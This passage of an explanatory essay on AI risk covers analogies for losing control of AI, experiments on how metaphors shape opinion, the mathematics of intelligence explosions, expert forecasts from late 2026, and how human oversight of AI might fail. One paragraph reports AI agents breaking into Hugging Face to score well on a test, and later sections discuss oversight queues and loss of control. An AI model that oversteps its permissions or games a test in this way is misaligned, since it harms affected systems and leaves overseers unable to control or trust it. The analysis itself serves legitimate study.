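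The author agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to settle the details, and offers a fable instead. Ev, a demigod, designs humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes. She gives them hunger, pain and a taste for sugar, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptives, and drugs that suppress the appetite she gave humans. Like an AI developer, Ev chose what her creations would find rewarding but could not foresee everything they would want once they could change their world.

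This is a better analogy, because it has a designer and doesn't depend on wasted learning. But Ev left humanity alone for 100,000 years, while developers can test an AI, study its workings and correct it as it runs. It is also unclear whether Ev should be disappointed, since more than eight billion people may be all she hoped for, and the storyteller can give her whatever aims the moral requires. The review also offers a guess that the change would take longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years, rather than happen in a single dramatic moment.

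Some also argue that alignment could extend further than ability. A person can firmly oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one. Similarly, if developers can give an AI preferences at all, those preferences might cover things that nobody yet knows how to do. People can also tell an AI what they want in plain language, whereas natural selection had no way to tell an ape what it was selecting for. The two sides disagree about whether the AI would still care about what people want after its abilities had changed greatly, and the comparison with apes can't settle that.

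### The broom and the monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), preferred fables. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may learn too late that they should have turned it off. He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know the spell to stop it. In Goethe's version, the apprentice splits the broom with an axe and then has two fetching water. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory that a computer runs for maximum output. The owner might be bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody wants, before realising that production should have stopped months earlier.

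Wiener also liked W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), in which a talisman grants wishes. A father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation when a machine kills his son.

In both stories people fail to say what they want and can't undo the result, which are real problems with machines too. But neither story contains a threshold of intelligence beyond which control is lost. The broom doesn't become cleverer, and it would have been just as dangerous on its first trip to the well if nobody could stop it. The first wish on the monkey's paw turns out as badly as any later one. So the fables support the claim that people may lose control of a machine with the wrong goal, but they give no evidence about whether this happens at a particular level of intelligence.

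Fables like "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" also fit some recent events better than the ape analogy does. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to do well in a test and chose means that nobody had intended, much as the apprentice's broom kept fetching water. The fit is imperfect because today's models usually understand what people mean much better than the broom does. But a model that understands an instruction may still fail to follow its intent if its training rewarded something else. In the fable, the master comes home and stops the broom with a spell, but people can't count on anyone being able to stop an AI that way.

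### What an analogy can prove

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, argued against most analogies for AI risk. He listed ten, including aliens, octopuses, nuclear weapons and an engineered virus, and complained that people mistake them for arguments. He also objected that analogies give listeners a detailed picture of AI even when the speaker has no detailed model of it.

Barnett's best point is about how people select analogies. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear your face off as an adult. Barnett saw no reason to choose a chimpanzee over a golden retriever, which people also raise, except that the chimpanzee suggests danger. Similarly, people who compare AI training to human evolution could instead compare it to a child's learning, which would suggest a different conclusion. Barnett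 allowed that an analogy can help explain an idea, and that it can count as weak evidence if someone looks for all the comparable cases and not just the frightening ones.

The usual defence is that many analogies are meant only to show that something is possible. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the example of an optimist who doesn't accept that a technology could ever do more harm than good. Cigarettes are enough to refute this, even though they are nothing like AI. A single case can prove that something is possible without showing how often it happens. Barnett accepted this too, and didn't object to using the chimpanzee to show that AI *could* turn on its makers.

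Some readers replied that Barnett couldn't avoid analogies either. He expected AI to fit into society gradually, and described this as a straightforward extension of current trends. But extending a trend assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is also a comparison. The objection is fair, although a trend at least consists of observations of AI.

Analogies also affect what people try to do about AI. In LawAI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas catalogued 55 of them, grouped by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. The list includes "brain", "tool", "alien", "slave" and "the new electricity". Maas argues that these analogies influence inventors, academics, which issues politicians take up and how they frame them, and finally laws and court decisions. Anyone who thinks of AI as a product, for example,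 will turn to product safety law, which may overlook dangers that arise before a company sells anything. In copyright cases, artists' lawyers have called image generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of pictures, while the other side has compared the generators to an art inspector who only takes measurements.

The 55 include no singularity, explosion or event horizon. Nearly all of them describe what AI is or does, whereas the threshold metaphors describe when everything changes. Threshold metaphors may therefore affect policy differently. People who expect a sudden break have a reason to prepare everything in advance, but those who believe it has already happened may see little point in preparing.

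### What metaphors do to readers

The best-known evidence that metaphors change opinions comes from experiments in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). Americans read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read a version that called crime a beast, and half read one that called it a virus. The researchers then asked what the city should do, and sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher punishment) and social reform (better schools, less poverty). In two later experiments, readers chose which issue to investigate first.

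| What differed between the two groups | People | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several phrases in the report | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| A word they gave a synonym for beforehand, with no metaphor in the report | 236 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence; readers chose an issue | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence; readers chose an issue | 172 | 31% | 36% |

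The metaphor made a difference of 17 or 18 percentage points when it came early and described the crime itself. Thinking about beasts beforehand had no effect, and neither did a metaphor at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in what follows. Hardly anyone noticed its influence, and in the first experiment only 3 per cent named the metaphor as what had influenced them most. Most named the crime figures, which were the same for everybody.

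Other researchers disputed the result. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, a 2014 follow-up, added a version without a metaphor and found no framing effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported that opinions about crime had since shifted, but that the metaphors still had an influence. The effect may therefore exist but be smaller and less dependable than the first experiments suggested. Maas adds that even in the original study, where the metaphor changed the size of the majority, most people who read about a virus still favoured enforcement.

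In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans for metaphors for AI between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted the 11,790 usable answers into 20 main types. The most common were a tool and a brain (10 per cent each), followed by a search engine (9 per cent). Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34 per cent. About 2 per cent of people compared AI to an unexplored realm such as the ocean or outer space, but they tended to write about discovery and wonder, so an image of the unknown doesn't have to be frightening.

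The metaphors helped predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, time and experience with AI tools explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust and 10 per cent of the variation in willingness. Adding the metaphors and the attitudes they implied raised these figures to 21 and 18 per cent. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, it can't establish whether calling AI a thief makes people distrust it or whether people who already distrust AI choose that metaphor.

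An experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, comes closer to showing cause and effect. The researchers analysed answers that 815 Americans gave before and after reading articles about AI. Four groups, with 718 people in all, read about either language models or recommendation systems, in wording that either did or didn't make the software sound human. For instance, one text mentioned how models "think", while its counterpart mentioned the mechanisms behind them. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including whether people feared losing control of AI.

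They reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. With the two technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control, favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change, and had less confidence in safety testing, with a factor of about 37. These factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The result for loss of control was inconclusive.

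The fifth group had no comparison group of its own, and its articles contained arguments as well as images, so the metaphor alone may not have changed anyone's mind. Hou and colleagues also did not test words such as "singularity". Their results suggest that reading human-like language once has little effect on opinions about AI, though years of exposure might have more.

### Words with two meanings

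A metaphor can benefit its user even if it persuades few readers. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that many AI terms combine a familiar meaning with a much narrower technical one. A model "hallucinates" when it produces a false statement, although it perceives nothing. "Reasoning" may mean only that it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. "Alignment" suggests harmony with human values, but in practice often means a good score on some limited measure. Companies and researchers attract attention and money through the familiar meaning, and can retreat to the technical one when somebody objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting". It doesn't require intent to deceive, because institutions may reward the ambiguity even if every speaker is sincere.

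Their evidence that the ambiguity is widespread is stronger than their evidence that anyone benefits from it. Sciences have long given everyday words narrower meanings, as physics did with "work", and people don't usually suspect them of trying to mislead anyone. The experiment by Hou and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that such wording quickly misleads the public, though investors and officials may respond differently.

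"Singularity" fits the pattern. Its strong sense suggests infinite speed or an unknowable future, while its weak sense, the one Hanson complained about, is only that superhuman AI would change a great deal. A speaker can get attention with the strong sense and defend only the weak one. This can help both a company that wants investors to think its product is about to transform the world and a campaigner who wants to alarm people about it.

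### When an analogy counts as evidence

There is a simple way to say how much an analogy should change anyone's mind. Ask how much more likely the known facts would be if a sudden break were coming than if it were not. In Bayes's rule,

odds afterwards = odds before × P(facts | break) / P(facts | no break).

Suppose somebody initially gives a sudden break a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises that chance only to about 22 per cent, while a ratio of 5 raises it to about 56 per cent. For the gorillas, the ratio is close to 1, because humans would have come to dominate them whether or not AI is going to escape its makers. It is also close to 1 for the fables, because people would have invented them in either case.

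Evolution could be better evidence, but only if the process that made the human leap abrupt is also at work in AI. Pope's rule, turned round, is that a precedent counts when we understand its cause and find the same cause in AI. Maxwell's billiard balls became accepted in physics in a similar way, by leading to a prediction that he could check. It would also help to choose the cases by a rule before looking at their outcomes. An estimate of how often new abilities escape earlier constraints should include the species, technologies and AI models in which this did not happen.

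Soares's analogy suggests a test. Researchers could train a series of increasingly capable models to accept shutdown in familiar tasks, then see how they behave in unfamiliar ones. If the models' skills carried over but their acceptance of shutdown did not, and this gap grew with capability, that would be evidence for his mechanism. If both carried over equally well, that would favour Pope. Soares has said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't say in advance which levels. He isn't reassured that models answer moral questions well, because he expects good behaviour before the turn anyway. He admits this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late.

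## Does self-improvement lead to a vertical wall?

The mathematics of growth can show what would have to be true for AI progress to run away. In the most extreme case, called singular growth, a quantity would reach infinity at a finite date, so its curve on a graph climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line. Many equations for recursive self-improvement contain such a wall. Hardly anyone expects AI to reach infinity, and it isn't always clear whether the wall reflects how AI would progress or only the form of the equation.

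### One equation, several kinds of growth

Most models begin with

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is some measure of AI's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that scales that speed. The exponent r describes how strongly current ability affects the speed. If r is 0, ability has no effect on the speed and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples the speed.

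Suppose A starts at 1 and first grows at a rate of 10 per cent a year:

| Year | r = 0 | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 7.39 | no value |

The difference is clearest in the doubling times. When r is ½, the first doubling takes about 8 years and the next about 12. When r is 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. When r is 2, the first doubling takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time approaches 10 years but never exceeds it, so the curve has a wall at year 10.

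Any r above 1 eventually produces a wall, but it may be far off. From the same starting conditions, the wall comes in year 100 if r is 1.1 and in year 1,000 if r is 1.01. After a century, the curve for 1.01 is only 1.7 times as high as the exponential one, though both have grown more than 20,000-fold. It would be hard to tell the two curves apart with rough data.

### The doomsday that passed in November

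The best-known forecast of this kind was about people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in *Science* under which the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, marked the day by explaining what went wrong. With t as the year, the formula is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

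Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted it to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Crowding slows the growth of most species, but they reasoned that people can communicate and work together, so a larger population might be better at supporting itself. In the notation above, their r is about 2.

The World Bank's figures, from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, show how the formula did:

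| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.30 | 5% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | 3.4 times too high |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.22 | 12 times too high |

The forecast was good for thirty years after publication. After that, the population would have had to double ever faster to match it. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts the implied doubling time at five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. According to *News just in* (Hart, 2026), the population actually took 48 years to grow from two billion to four billion, and another 48 to reach eight billion.

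The formula failed because people chose to have fewer children, not because food or space ran out. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for that choice. Women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2.

As Time reported in 1960, von Foerster did not expect infinitely many people either. The calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years each way, and its day, 13 November, was his birthday. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the article with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that his point was that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves. The article called for a way to control population growth, so Cohen's criticism applies more to the formula than to von Foerster.

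Past growth was also less regular than the formula suggested. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, then gradually became faster than that. It became hyperbolic, the kind of growth that leads to a wall, only around 1700, and the fit puts that wall at 2030.

A feedback loop can be real and fit the data for centuries, yet still break because one of its links depends on a choice. More people probably do produce more ideas, but people eventually stopped having more children as they grew richer. In AI, the corresponding choice is whether to use each new system to build the next. Companies could decide not to, which Chalmers thought was the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. But a company that stops may lose its market to one that continues, whereas a couple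 with two children loses nothing if the neighbours have five.

### Faster than exponential, but no wall

Even if every link holds, the wall depends on the form of the equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces kA^r with an unspecified function, f(A), and asks which functions produce a wall. The time needed for a small rise in A is the size of the rise divided by the speed, f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, to infinity gives

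t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The condition also requires f(A) to stay above zero, since otherwise A would stop rising.

If f(A) is a power of A, growth is either exponential or slower, or it hits a wall. Other functions fall in between. If f(A) is A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. If the first doubling took exactly a year, the second half a year and the third a third of a year, A would double about 80 times in five years and more than 12,000 times in ten. That is vastly faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite on every date because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no upper limit. If f(A) is A(log A)² instead, there is a wall.

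Ord gives a way the form A log A could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they benefit a little from each other's work, then their combined output is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had suggested the same form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Although he was one of the main popularisers of the singularity, Kurzweil doubted that growth could become infinite, and said it was hard to explain how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

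Among smooth curves, this middle ground is narrow, and a small change in the returns to research could move growth out of it. It becomes much wider once the model includes the time that research takes.

### Why each round has to get shorter

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as though an AI became slightly better at research every instant and immediately used the gain. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test the next system first. Ord compares this to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The howl seems to rise smoothly, but the volume increases in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound has to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone each time. For AI, the steps may last months or years.

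If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at the rate A², with k equal to 1, the wall is at year 1. If each round instead takes a year and adds A² to A, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is explosive, but A is finite after every round, and only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. No rate of improvement can produce a wall if rounds have a minimum length.

A wall therefore requires the generation time, the time one round takes, to shrink towards zero. Ord proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient:

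1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. A grows without limit as the rounds go on. The gains may shrink, as long as they don't add up to a finite total.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed becomes infinite after four years. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, remarks that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would then imply its own breakdown, through acceleration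 rather than the slowdown most people expect.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because chips take time to make. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, for a total of 46.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month. At the end of year 4, when computing speed would have reached infinity without this limit, it has risen 64-fold. From then on it grows exponentially, doubling every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. By the end of year 5, it has risen 262,144-fold in total.

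Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method may take decades to develop, and a better way of pretraining a model (the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data) may take months. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, within seconds, but repeating that step alone, with the model unchanged, would probably soon stop helping. If generation times can't approach zero, gains that keep growing would normally produce faster-than-exponential growth without a wall.

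A loop without a wall can be far more dangerous than one with a wall, so the wall is a poor measure of danger. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the generation time shrinks as 1/n and each round multiplies A by 2^A. This loop has no wall, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. Yet if A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, A has 620 digits after four rounds, or 25 months. In the second, the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a wall about a hundred years away, but after fifty years A has grown by only about 69.

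### Walls that come from the measure

Some apparent walls would disappear if people measured the same progress differently. Suppose an AI fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and the failure rate drops by one percentage point each year. The rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero after ten years. But the average number of tasks per failure starts at 10 and reaches 20 after five years, 100 after nine and 1,000 after 9.9. It becomes infinite at year 10, although all that happens then is that the AI stops making mistakes at those tasks. The formula is 100/(10 − t), where t is the time in years, and it has the form of the simplest mathematical singularity, C/(T − t).

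Ord gives this example in terms of the mean time between failures, a measure engineers use for machines, and compares it to the physics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates. A wall in the mean time between failures is like the singularity at the horizon, because it comes from the choice of measure.

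The same caution applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon of the evaluation organisation METR. It measures the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at that kind of work, but the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Similarly, unlimited computing efficiency might not help AI with subjects whose answers can't be checked automatically.

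Whether progress counts as exponential depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether there is a vertical wall depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. People who disagree about whether to measure a quantity or its logarithm should therefore still agree on whether there is a wall, but they may not if one of their measures has a maximum, as a percentage does.

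### Sudden abilities in language models

Language models once seemed to offer direct evidence of sudden jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models alone would not predict it. They catalogued 137 examples.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Quanta Magazine reported that larger models got more and more of the digits right in addition problems, even where a test that accepted only perfect answers showed a leap. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each one right independently. If it is right 50 per cent of the time on each digit, it gets the whole answer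 right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, at 90 per cent 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent 90 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that a smoothly rising score can look like a sudden jump when a benchmark reports only passes and failures.

Later work has found jumps that this doesn't explain. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition, each from a different random starting point, and tested them on longer sums. The results still fell into separate clusters on a continuous measure of error, so the pass mark alone had not caused the split. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Du and colleagues that abilities appear when a model's error at predicting text falls to a certain threshold, even on continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase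 Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) concludes that the shape of a benchmark curve can't settle the dispute. The best evidence for a real change would be a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the new ability, but researchers have not yet looked for such a mechanism for most of the 137 abilities.

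Some jumps are therefore probably real, though fewer than people first thought. None of them is evidence for a wall, because once a model suddenly learns to add, it can't get any better at adding. They do show that smooth growth in the resources put into AI can produce abrupt changes in what it can do, which may matter more to the people supervising it.

### How a finite explosion might unfold

Ord describes an explosion that speeds up and then slows down, in four phases. At first people do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

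That ceiling might be far below the level of the best possible mind. Silicon chips or neural networks may have limits that other designs would not share. The training data may lack knowledge that nobody has put into words, or the first AI in the series may have a flaw that its successors inherit. The Sun's energy would limit even a perfect design for a long time. Different explosions could therefore stop at different levels, and the resulting AI would not necessarily be close to omniscient.

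People living through the second phase could easily mistake it for the approach to a wall. Suppose some measure of ability, A, grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Under many economic models, this would count as the start of singular growth. But if the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would stay finite at every date. It would be about 1,300 times its starting value after a year and three trillion times after two.

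### Do new ideas come too slowly?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He also points to physical limits and to bottlenecks, where the slowest necessary step sets the pace of the whole process. Computer chips are the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling chip density at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

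This is strong evidence that research gets harder, but it doesn't show that self-improvement would stall. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings, and over roughly the same four decades chip density doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of research effort therefore yielded about five doublings of density. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, cite a similar ratio for computing power per dollar, though they expect it to be lower for cognitive work alone and as chips approach physical limits. If the chips themselves did the research, five doublings of density would far outweigh the extra difficulty.

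Economists have a model that sets these forces against each other. As Ord presents it,

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where A is now the computing efficiency of AI, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because the easiest ideas go first. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth would be slower than exponential. But if AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. L then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^r again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, which means that extra researchers help more than the growing difficulty hurts.

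Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and two colleagues used this approach in 2026. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson had considered another version, in which AI speeds up its own training and so shortens the time between generations. They did not assume that this speedup could continue forever.

The ratio λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Estimates by the research group Epoch for several areas of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5. The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters, assuming that the first doubling takes a year, the stock of chips is fixed and AI researchers never duplicate each other's work.

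| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Time for the second doubling | Wall in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 years | None |
| 1.2 | 11 months | After about 9 years |
| 3.6 | 7 months | After about 2.5 years |

The best estimate is only just above the threshold for accelerating progress, and the range includes values below it. Davidson and colleagues therefore give about even odds that progress in software alone would accelerate once AI does all the research. They raise this to about 75 per cent if AI also designs the chips, and to about 90 per cent if robots build the chip factories too. These figures leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

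By the same estimates, delays and physical limits would make the curve depart from the equation. Training a leading model takes about three months, though people can improve an existing one much faster. New chip designs take many months to reach data centres in quantity, and new factories take years. Davidson and colleagues expect these delays to shrink as technology improves, but the delays still make a very sudden change unlikely. They guess that software could become about 10¹³ times as efficient, or some 43 doublings, before reaching physical limits. Based on recent progress, they think this would produce about four advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

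This model differs from an intelligence explosion in Good's sense because, as Ord points out, it describes more and more workers of the same ability, which he calls a labour explosion. Ord regards it as a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter. That makes sense, but nobody has measured the returns to that work, which are the most important part of the argument.

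### The evidence and forecasts of late 2026

AI does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, which shows that the self-improvement loop has begun to operate. But that share doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If AI did half of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go twice as fast. At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. Even a small remainder therefore limits the speed-up, and it may include experiments that need scarce chips, which extra AI researchers would have to share.

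In September 2026, deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They urged governments to act. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued that no explosion was imminent.

The forecasts of November 2026 differ mainly on whether better software alone would be enough for AI progress to keep speeding itself up. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that this would happen within three years, with AI getting so much more out of a fixed stock of chips that the process continued through many tenfold gains. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to justify more confidence, and his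 median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 per cent. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and expected weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data to "melt away" soon afterwards.

Christiano once expected a slow catastrophe. Unless development slows down, he now sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, expects superintelligence by 2030 and answers his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He has long argued that today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, so his forecast doesn't assume they can already replace office workers.

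These numbers are judgements, and they differ less than the arguments around them suggest. Someone who gives 20 per cent and someone who gives 50 per cent can both think governments should prepare. The estimate of 1.2 doublings has a range wide enough to support either figure.

### What would settle the matter

Ord concludes that observers can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion from the returns they see over a limited period, unless they have an independent reason to trust the form of the equation. Whether growth blows up depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and faster growth at one level can make up for slower growth at another. Near the dividing line, tiny differences in the returns lead to very different outcomes, and current measures of AI ability are too rough to detect those differences.

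People need to know how much more capable AI could become within the next few months or years, not whether its growth could be infinite. Several measurements would help. Ord suggests that laboratories might have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from answers that a computer can check. If those times kept falling, growth could speed up even if each new model brought the same gain, but if they stayed at three months, the pace would depend on the size of the gains.

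A more direct test would be to give automated researchers a fixed stock of chips and see how long each doubling of efficiency took. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about almost exactly this. It would count heavily against an explosion driven by software alone if the doubling times grew longer while AI did nearly all the work, and heavily in favour if they grew shorter over many doublings. Experimenters would also have to test whether more efficient systems were better at research that a computer can't easily mark. Otherwise they might mistake a labour explosion for an intelligence explosion, or see a wall that was only an artefact of how they measured progress.

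The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), doubts that the AI safety debate should centre on this question. The mathematics partly supports him. Control depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast people can respond, just as a reactor's operators can manage a growing reaction if it grows slowly enough. AI could improve too fast for people to respond without a wall, and even without any acceleration. Ord imagines that automation makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else about the curve. AI would then advance by ten years' worth of human-led research every year. If a parliament took two years to pass a law, AI would by then be twenty years' worth of such research ahead of the systems the law was meant to govern.

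## Does human oversight fail suddenly or by degrees?

If losing control of AI is like crossing an event horizon, oversight works up to a certain point and then stops. Alternatively, oversight may get worse gradually as the capability gap between an AI system and its human or machine supervisor widens. On this view, the rate of decline depends on the task, so people might become unable to oversee an AI's military planning while they can still check its mathematics.

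The answer matters to anyone deciding whether the next AI system is safe to use. A company can measure a gradual decline in oversight and set a limit, but if oversight fails suddenly, a perfect record with this year's model is poor evidence about next year's.

### Too slow to intervene

People can lose control of a machine that is no cleverer than they are. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that machines outdo people at many tasks through speed and precision alone. People may be able to understand what such a machine does, but if they work it out only after it has finished, their criticism comes too late. Because people act so slowly, Wiener wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He thought people's understanding of a machine should develop at the same pace as its performance.

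An off switch doesn't solve this problem. Wiener, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), warned that the operators of an automatic system lose track of the steps it takes to reach its conclusions. They may then have no reason to stop it until the damage is done, even if stopping it would be easy.

Humans could lose control of an AI because it acts too fast for them to supervise, or because it is too intelligent for them to follow its reasoning. More time would help with the first problem but not the second.

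Human oversight can fail at a sharp threshold because people are slow. Suppose a team can check an average of ten AI decisions an hour, every decision has to wait for approval, and both the arrival of decisions and the time each check takes vary at random. By the standard formula for such queues, the average time to approval is 1/(10 − d) hours, where d is the average number of decisions that arrive each hour. That is 12 minutes if d is 5, an hour if it is 9 and ten hours if it is 9.9. At 10, the backlog grows without limit. This is the simplest mathematical singularity again, and here it marks a real limit, the rate at which the team can check decisions.

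The team can avoid a sudden failure by checking only a random sample. The share it checks then falls smoothly as the pace rises, from half at 20 decisions an hour to a tenth at 100 and a hundredth at 1,000. In this case, whether oversight fails suddenly or by degrees depends on a rule that people choose. If they insist on approving everything, they keep control but hold up the work, so they are strongly tempted to switch to sampling.

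### Why checking can be easier than producing

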